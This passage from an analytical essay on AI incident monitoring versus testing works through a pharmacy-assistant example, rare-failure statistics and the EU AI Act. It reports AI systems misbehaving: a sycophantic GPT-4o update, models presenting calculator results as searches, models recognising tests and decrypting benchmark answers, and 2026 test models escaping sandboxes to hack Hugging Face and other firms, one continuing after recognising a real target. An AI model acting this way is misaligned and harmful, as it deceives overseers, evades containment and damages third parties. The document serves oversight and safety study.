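However, a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was not better on average. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight of 11 cases. A warning is most valuable in those cases, but a developer cannot know in advance which ones they will be.

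The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as if it came from a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. They could find the error only because they measured again after release, which is a strong reason to check such forecasts through monitoring.

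Agents are harder to simulate because they take actions as well as answer questions. If an unreleased model could send emails or delete files during a replay, it might cause the damage the developer was trying to predict. For coding agents, the team had another language model generate the tools' responses instead. This simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of earlier tool responses. It also had read-only access to some network services, so the replay was not fully isolated from real systems.

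The team tested the result on about 120,000 recorded tasks by OpenAI staff. They gave a judging model a real ending and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A better judge might still notice differences, so the test shows only that the simulation was realistic enough to fool this model.

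Outsiders can use a similar method without access to private data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9 percent of the time. This is also testing. The age of the conversations affects how closely the test resembles current use, but not whether it counts as testing.

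### Trials on a small share of users

A trial on live users looks like an ordinary experiment to the developer. Suppose the pharmacy moves 20,000 randomly chosen customers to a new version of its assistant for a week and keeps another 20,000 on the old version for comparison. The pharmacy controls which version answers each customer, but not what customers ask. By the end of the week, 24 customers using the new version and 8 using the old one have complained about wrong advice on medicines.

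If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 100 trials. The pharmacy can therefore be fairly confident that the new version is worse. Ordinary monitoring rarely gives such a clear comparison, because users usually all switch to a new version at about the same time, and other things change too.

For incident monitoring, the 32 people matter more than the total. Any of them may have followed the advice, so somebody has to read every complaint and contact those in danger. That includes the eight who used the old version, who serve only as a baseline in the experiment. The pharmacy therefore has to monitor for incidents while it runs the experiment.

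Before the trial begins, the pharmacy should therefore have people ready to handle complaints and a rule for ending it early, such as stopping after one confirmed injury. A team that regards the week as just an experiment may wait until Sunday for the final figures while customers keep getting bad advice.

Staged releases are similar. OpenAI first made Astra available to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying users over the following days, so incident monitoring had to begin with those organisations.

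### Attacking a service that people are using

A red-teamer can also attack the assistant on the pharmacy's public website. The findings are then more realistic than those from a laboratory copy, because the model, safeguards and connections to other systems are exactly those that customers use. If the tester obtains the dangerous answer through an invented customer account, the result is still a red-team finding, because the assistant was not doing real work in that conversation.

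Such attacks can confuse the people who monitor the service, because their classifier will flag the tester's messages just as it would a criminal's. A week of red-teaming could make attacks appear to have tripled. The pharmacy should mark the test accounts in its logs and exclude them from its incident counts. But it may be useful not to tell the reviewers in advance, so that the attacks also test the monitoring, as an auditor's planted conversation would.

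### Repeating tests after release

Developers also repeat their tests once a system is in use. Rao and colleagues recommend this, and their broad definition counts it as monitoring. Under the narrower rule, a repeated benchmark is still a test. It could show that the assistant's score on questions about medicines has fallen from 96 to 91 percent since last month, but not whether any customer has taken the wrong pill.

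People looking for incidents can still use the result to decide where to start. If the score fell between 3 and 10 May, for example, the pharmacy could search that week's conversations about medicines instead of the whole month's.

Repeating the measurements is worthwhile even if the model's weights stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. They warn that changes to the models' standing instructions and other adjustments complicate this comparison. Those adjustments are also a reason to keep measuring, because a test on release day measures the product only as it was that day.

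Developers have to test each new version of a model before release, so pre-deployment testing continues for as long as they update the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on an October update to two models, covers tests of jailbreaks, mental health conversations and false statements. One test measures performance on cases that users had flagged. When a user flags a false statement in a real conversation, the flag is a signal for monitoring, and OpenAI can later use the same case to test a new version.

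### Tests made from past incidents

OpenAI's evaluation of whether a model stays within its authorised target began with a real breach, but OpenAI gave Astra the work only to test it. OpenAI also keeps jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and tries them on new models. For Astra, it combined these with new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which programs search for weaknesses.

The new attacks are important because a developer can become very good at preventing only the last incident. Astra had a perfect result on the test inspired by the Hugging Face breach, compared with Sol's 48 percent, but this shows only that Astra has stopped doing one particular thing in circumstances that OpenAI already understood. The difference was smaller when OpenAI simulated the use of both models on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious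 misaligned behaviour as Sol did, which is a considerable improvement but far from eliminates the problem.

In addition to using these results, OpenAI reports in its safety overview for Astra that it monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. A flag in the simulation helps predict how the model will behave, but someone has to check a flag from a customer's account quickly because the model may have just deleted the customer's files.

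### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on knowing whether the system was doing real work, which is not always clear. It is sensible to treat doubtful cases as production, because if the pharmacy mistakes a test for real use, a reviewer wastes a few minutes, but the opposite mistake could leave an injured customer without help.

The rule also misclassifies some real harm. Suppose the red-teamer on the pharmacy's website tricks the assistant into revealing a real customer's prescriptions. The assistant produced that output only because a tester attacked it, so under the rule it counts as a red-team finding. But a stranger has now read the customer's medical details, so the pharmacy should also record the disclosure as an incident and may have to tell the customer about it. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a model under test breaks into another organisation's computers.

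The rule cannot separate the activities if a system learns continuously from its users. If the pharmacy's assistant adjusts its weights every night according to which answers customers liked, each conversation both serves a customer and trains the model. Customers may prefer reassuring answers, so the assistant could gradually learn to describe more drug combinations as safe. An engineer who notices this has found a fault in training and perhaps several incidents. The engineer should stop the nightly training and look for customers who have already followed the advice.

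## Why the scope is restricted to production operation

Restricting incident monitoring to production is a choice about what one activity should cover. It does not mean that AI systems do harm only after release, since a model under test can damage a stranger's computers. The case for the restriction is that watching for harm in real use deserves its own records and procedures, for five reasons:

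1. Some failures are too rare to appear in tests.
2. The conditions of a test differ from those of real use.
3. An incident rate needs a count of real use, and failures that testers provoke would distort it.
4. Real harm creates duties to victims and authorities that a test finding does not.
5. Recording provoked failures as incidents would discourage hard testing.

Somebody has to watch a system in production because some failures are rare and conditions differ from those in testing. The argument for keeping test findings out of the incident record depends instead on counting, duties and incentives.

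### Failures too rare for tests

Suppose testers ask a pharmacy's AI assistant n questions and get n safe answers. If the true chance of a dangerous answer is p, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A cautious tester wants the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the result, and the usual choice is the p that would produce a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

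(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in 100 million uses |
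|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail 30,000 times in 100 million uses, though it might not fail at all. Testers would need about 3 million trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. If each trial were an hour-long agent task, that would take about 340 years of running time. A service with 100 million uses a day would produce the same failure about 100 times a day.

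Drug trials have the same limit. Before European approval, a standard medicine is studied in a median of 1,708 people. If none of them has a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as one patient in 570.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If testers ask the same 100 questions 100 times each, they have 10,000 results but may have learned about only 100 situations. A small change of wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each. When they asked the model Phi-4 how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at less than one in a million, but at 19 percent for the most dangerous rewording.

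### Forecasting what testers have not seen

One objection to the argument from rarity is that testers can estimate how likely a failure is without waiting for it to happen. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that usually gets a refusal may get dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of such an answer the question's elicitation probability. They measure it for every question in a small test set, including questions that have not yet produced a bad answer.

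The worst question in a large set is usually more dangerous than the worst in a small one, and Jones and colleagues found that the danger grows regularly with the size of the set. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 questions has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 100,000 questions will have a probability of about 1 in 60. The actual method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are.

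When the team used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for misuse, such as requests for help making dangerous chemicals, were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

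This information is useful, and ordinary testing would not have provided it, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of 1 percent for the worst question could mean 0.1 percent or 10 percent. To save computing power, most of the misuse experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. The team tested increases in scale of up to a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. They also assumed that the test questions and the real ones came from the same source.

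Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure the individual probabilities. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal calculations so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers in 50 of 500 attempts, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. The team estimated probabilities of roughly that size from 500 samples, whereas testers using the unaltered model would need 30,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one such answer. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has. The team tried it only on single answers from small models that do not reason before replying.

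Finding out what rare failures look like is harder. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) collected a billion short answers from a very small model to get a reliable sample of its rare misbehaviour, then compared ways of producing similar examples with fewer runs. No method was both efficient and faithful. Instructing the model to misbehave took few runs, but its output differed considerably from the genuine examples. Training it on genuine examples eventually came closer, but took about a million runs just to do as well as the efficient methods.

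Forecasting weakens the claim that tests cannot warn of rare failures, and a developer that has the resources should use it. But forecasters have to decide in advance which behaviour to measure. Even an accurate forecast that 30 customers will get dangerous advice next month does not identify those customers, though it would be a strong reason to watch production more closely. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method during deployment to estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk.

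Replaying real conversations with a new model can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has a 90 percent chance of missing it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A failure can also be common in use and still get through testing because nobody measured it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

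OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad behaviour could reach a great many people.

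The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that users' ratings probably added to the flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The tests before release generally looked good, and the few users in a live trial liked the model. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of the company's release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

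The case supports monitoring in production, with two qualifications. First, people relied on the model's answers during the live trial, so the trial was itself a form of production use, but its results were misleading because OpenAI measured whether users liked the model. Satisfied users can still come to harm, so monitors have to look for harm as well as complaints. Second, the expert testers had noticed a problem before release, and OpenAI could have avoided the episode without monitoring by taking them more seriously.

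OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery to its release process and committing to block releases over such problems, even when trial results look good. These changes should help with flattery, but OpenAI made them after users had revealed the gap in its testing.

### New users, tools and long sessions

New users ask questions that earlier users did not, and they connect the system to other software. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error in their replays. They calculate that a perfect copy of the production environment would have reduced their largest error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of 21 to about 2.5, so changes in what people asked mattered less than the software around the model. They suspect that much of the error arose because they generated the replays with a different system from the one used in production, a problem they have since corrected.

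Agents are harder to test because a single task can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools, each of which may fail or return something unexpected. Long sessions also cause failures, as when OpenAI's long-running model became worse at remembering its instructions.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can also tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real record. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older ones.

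These scores depend partly on how the researchers chose the records. Every model judged records produced by Claude models to be more like real use, so a different mix of sources could change the ranking. Li and colleagues also measured only what models can recognise when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted.

The ability to recognise tests has spread quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from recognising almost no tests to nearly matching American models in a few months. Recognition can also spoil a test of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

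Safety tests are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, and the evidence on whether this happens is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work tentative because the experiment took only a few days and the comparison used a single task. If the effect is general, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it look safer than it is.

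Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern when they compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable production use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

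The two findings may be compatible, because the line peralice added mentioned agent behaviour and so gave the model a hint about the test's purpose. Either way, a developer cannot assume that real behaviour will be slightly better or slightly worse than test behaviour and adjust the score accordingly.

Developers do not always publish enough to show how a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit records, Anthropic's automated judge linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a choice the model made, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

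### Making tests more realistic

One response is to build tests that models cannot recognise, and Williams and colleagues made considerable progress on this. When they asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, often because of simple clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. For ordinary chat, a developer can therefore largely remove the signs of a test by starting from real conversations.

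The most serious dangers are harder to test this way. Few real conversations give a model a chance to sabotage its developer, so testers have to invent the situation. In one set of invented tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations.

A replay also begins with something a user wrote to an older model. If the new model can book appointments and the old one could not, nobody in the recorded conversations will have asked to move a kidney patient's appointment. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Testing the new model with a real booking system and real patients could harm those patients.

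Better tests will probably narrow the gap, and a developer with very good ones might reasonably spend less on monitoring. But the developer would still need to find the customers who had received bad advice.

### Counting incidents against real use

An incident count means little without a measure of how much people used the system. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has 2 million conversations with customers in May, and staff confirm 20 incidents, or 10 per million. In June the customer figures are the same, but red-teamers also make 4,000 attacks, of which 180 succeed. If the pharmacy records those successes as incidents, its rate rises to almost 100 per million, although customers are no less safe. If the red-teamers make no attacks in July, the rate falls back to 10, and the assistant seems to have improved tenfold.

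The incident rate also depends on the unit. The same 20 incidents might be one for every 100,000 conversations or one for every 20,000 customers. If customers start having longer conversations, the rate per conversation can rise while the rate per message stays the same, so the pharmacy has to choose one unit and keep to it.

Production counts are also biased, because many victims never complain and classifiers miss cases. If 100 incidents happen every month and the pharmacy improves its detection from 40 of them to 80, its recorded rate doubles even though nothing has got worse. A company that wants a low rate can stop looking for incidents. Some records also leave out whole groups of users. The rates that Williams and colleagues published exclude OpenAI's coding product, Codex, and all use through its programming interface, where agents do much of their work.

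These errors are serious, but the pharmacy can sometimes estimate them. Suppose its classifier finds 60 real incidents in a month, customer complaints reveal 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The classifier found 24 of the 40 incidents that customers complained about, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of the rest, there were about 100 incidents in total. The two lists contain 76 different incidents, so about 24 appear on neither. The true total is probably higher, because both methods tend to catch the same obvious harms.

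Researchers can work out a true rate from a deliberately distorted sample if they know how they distorted it. Angell and colleagues do this when they correct for their altered model. The pharmacy cannot make the same correction, because a red-teamer who tries a wording on a hunch does not know how much rarer that wording is among customers. The pharmacy can still publish the red-team results separately, as 180 successes in 4,000 attacks.

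This is a good argument for keeping two counts, though they do not require separate departments or databases. A single record would work if each failure were clearly marked to show whether it happened in real use.

### Duties to the people harmed

If a customer takes ibuprofen with warfarin on the assistant's advice and starts to bleed, the pharmacy owes her a prompt warning and perhaps compensation. It may also have a legal deadline for informing a regulator. If a tester gets the same answer from a copy of the assistant that nobody uses, the pharmacy has no patient to warn and can spend a month repairing the assistant carefully.

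Mixing test findings with real incidents could delay help. If 180 test findings and 20 real incidents arrive in the same queue and staff deal with them in order, an injured customer could wait behind dozens of reports in which no one was harmed. Sorting by urgency would solve this, but only if each report makes clear whether the harm was real.

Some test findings do create duties to outsiders. If customers are already using the tested version, a hazard found in testing is also present in production, and the pharmacy may need to warn them or switch off a feature before anyone is hurt.

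Near misses fit this argument less well. If a pharmacist spots the AI assistant's mistake before the customer leaves the shop, nobody is injured and there may be nobody to compensate. Incident monitoring still covers near misses because the same mistake could injure the next customer, not because the pharmacy owes a victim something.

The duties also depend on who was harmed, not on what the developer was doing at the time, so they still apply when a test damages another organisation's computers. The argument from duties therefore supports a separate procedure for real harm. The only reason it supports restricting the scope to production is that people outside the developer normally encounter the system there.

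### Keeping testers willing to find failures

A red-teamer succeeds by making the system fail. Suppose one team tries 400 difficult attacks and finds three serious faults, while another tries 50 easy ones and finds none. If every success counted as an incident, the first team's product would have the worse safety record because its testers were better. Managers who had to defend that record to customers, insurers or the press would have a reason to order easier tests. California's legislators avoided a similar problem when they exempted deception that a test is designed to elicit.

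If counting provoked failures discourages testing, counting real incidents probably also discourages companies from looking for them to some extent. But there are stronger reasons to accept this drawback for real incidents. An injured customer has an interest in the company finding out what happened. She can also go to a doctor, a lawyer or a journalist, so a company that does not look may still be exposed. By contrast, if a company cancels a difficult test, outsiders may never know that it planned one.

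Alternatively, a law or contract could promise that people who test in good faith, stay within agreed limits and report what they find will not face lawsuits, fines or the loss of their accounts. This would help outside researchers more than a narrow definition of "incident", because a researcher who fears being sued gains little from having the results classified as "test findings".

Legal protection would do less for a developer's own staff, who seldom fear a lawsuit from their employer but may fear being blamed for a bad quarterly figure. A law that protected testers from penalties would not stop a newspaper from ranking companies by their number of "incidents" or correct the distorted rates.

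Legislators would also have to decide who counts as a tester, since a thief caught accessing a pharmacy's records could claim to have been testing its security. Protecting the tester should not remove the pharmacy's duty to a customer whose records the test exposed.

If the only aim were to encourage hard testing, legally protecting testers and clearly labeling every failure they provoke would work about as well as the restriction, and better for outside testers. A developer can have both, because the restriction narrows what the developer counts as an incident, while legal protection limits what can happen to the person who found the fault.

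The restriction could tempt a company to describe a live trial on 20,000 customers as a "test" and leave their injuries out of its incident record, although the trial took place in production. The company should therefore keep a full record of the failures its testers provoke, including how many attempts they made, so that an outside reviewer can check that no real injury has been recorded as a provoked failure.

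## Harm done before release and the case for a wider scope

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can hurt outsiders while it is still inside the company that built it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a thief could copy the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue a goal that nobody gave it, possibly even during training. The paper accepts that checking a product before sale works for cars and toys, where the customer bears most of the risk. But it compares AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens, who have to take precautions long before anyone applies their work. If METR is right, the case for limiting incident monitoring to production is weaker, because that limit makes most sense when outsiders rarely encounter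 an AI system before then.

In the spring and summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least four outside organisations.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, a research model the company never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards. The models were trying to find the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the models discussed with one another were among those 198.

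OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw a model exchanging unauthorised messages with other models, and saw forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
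| 5 July | After an internal service failed, staff found that models had taken control of it | OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and on 20 July it linked the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company |

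The models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

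Some outsiders had been affected more than six weeks before the July breach. On 26 May, models in a separate research run found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the internet and used such tokens to create a repository on the site. This was unauthorised use of strangers' accounts, though OpenAI has no evidence that it led to the breach.

The three warnings came about 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in began. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff had identified the right test on 27 June. Detection worked at least partly, but the people who received the warnings either lacked important information or underestimated the danger.

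### Anthropic's search of its test records

After OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

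Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models used only basic hacking methods.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in all four runs that the company's systems were real but did not stop.

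Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it identified the target as real.

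Anthropic did not notice any of these attacks at the time, and neither did the two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July. Complaints from victims can reveal what a developer has missed in production, but these victims did not know they had been attacked.

Anthropic's records already contained the evidence, but in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had only a 4 percent chance of finding one of them. A targeted search was far more effective. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July.

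Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had false information about their surroundings. This distinction makes little difference to the organisations that lost data. Anthropic's explanation fairly describes how the attacks began, but it does not fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

### What production safeguards would have caught

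Both companies say that the safeguards on their released models would have caught or blocked this behaviour. OpenAI's include filters for dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before the first model carries them out. The companies had left such safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them.

OpenAI's evidence is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Its filters would have flagged the models' output in the hacking test as unsafe. But the test consisted of hacking, so the filters would presumably also have flagged models that stayed inside the test environment. If 10,000 runs all trigger an alert and 20 of them reach the internet, the alerts do not help identify those 20.

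The case for the reviewing model is more convincing. It flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record from the breach that OpenAI tested. In a separate experiment, the standing instructions and software from OpenAI's products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it ran them after learning what had gone wrong.

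If these results are right, they are a reason to monitor more than production use. Developers remove a model's safeguards mainly for research and testing, and the model is more dangerous without them, so a developer that monitors only its products misses the more dangerous version.

Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to turn off blocking, but not monitoring, because a monitor can record what the model does and alert staff without interfering with the test. OpenAI could have measured its models' hacking ability and still received an alert when one of them left the test environment.

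OpenAI also admitted in its technical report that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on coding by its own staff rather than on research workloads. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, adds that the company monitored many of its training runs, but not the tests involved in the breach. Much of the monitoring therefore covered real work, as a restriction to production would suggest, but the damage came from testing.

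OpenAI estimates that the monitor it was using in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This probably overstates what monitoring would have achieved in July, because OpenAI had studied the breach by late August. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

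OpenAI's statements are good evidence against using the restriction to decide where to look for danger, but they do not weaken the reasons for counting real use separately from tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI made these changes without redefining its tests as deployment.

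### Whether the AI Act covers a test

The European Commission may have to decide whether a developer breaks the EU's AI Act when an unreleased model escapes from a test. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The reason given in Recital 25 (as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu) is that the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The exclusion also covers research aimed at developing a product.

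The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's wording makes it difficult to argue that a test falls into this category once a model reaches a real company. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that such testing involves human participants and prior approval from the authorities. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and OpenAI had intended to keep its models inside a closed environment. The detailed rules in Article 60, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, also concern high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models.

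The lack of approval alone should not decide the question, because a company could then keep the exclusion by not asking for permission. It matters more that neither developer was trying to conduct a real-world trial. An accidental escape is different from a trial, and the Act has no specific rule for it.

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that this duty begins only when a developer places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with its research model. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market (SpringLex, *Article 3 Definitions*).

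The case for applying Article 55 is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's August report describes GPT-5.6 as commercially available. If Sol was already on the EU market on 11 July, it was not being tested before release, so Article 2(8) would not exclude the test and Article 55 would apply to the model. Sol played a smaller part in the breach. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

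The Act does impose at least one duty on developers before release. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that a company has to inform the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will be among the most advanced. This duty to announce a model is much narrower than a duty to report everything the model does in tests.

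A lawyer and a Commission official disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting a system into service. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews reported that the breach affected customers in the EU.

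The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having rules, but it does not show that the current Act contains them, because a virus that escapes has not been placed on the market. Scannell's reading fits the text better for OpenAI's research model, while the Commission has a better case for Sol if it was on sale in the EU at the time.

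Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

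By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Treating them that way might avoid a dispute over incident reporting, but the Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risks covers research on an unreleased model.

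The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after both sets of breaches, although the duties had already applied to new models for a year.

Even if the AI Act's research exclusion applies, developers must still comply with the rest of EU law. In the United States, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Such laws can punish unauthorised access or compensate victims, but they do not necessarily ensure that an AI regulator promptly learns what happened.

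### California's treatment of internal use

California's SB 53 has no general exclusion for research. Its definition of a critical safety incident does not require a model to have been released, so a developer cannot avoid reporting just because no customer had access to the model. The state's reporting form must also include a question about whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a frontier model. The law does not define internal use, but a developer's test of its own model would fit the ordinary meaning.

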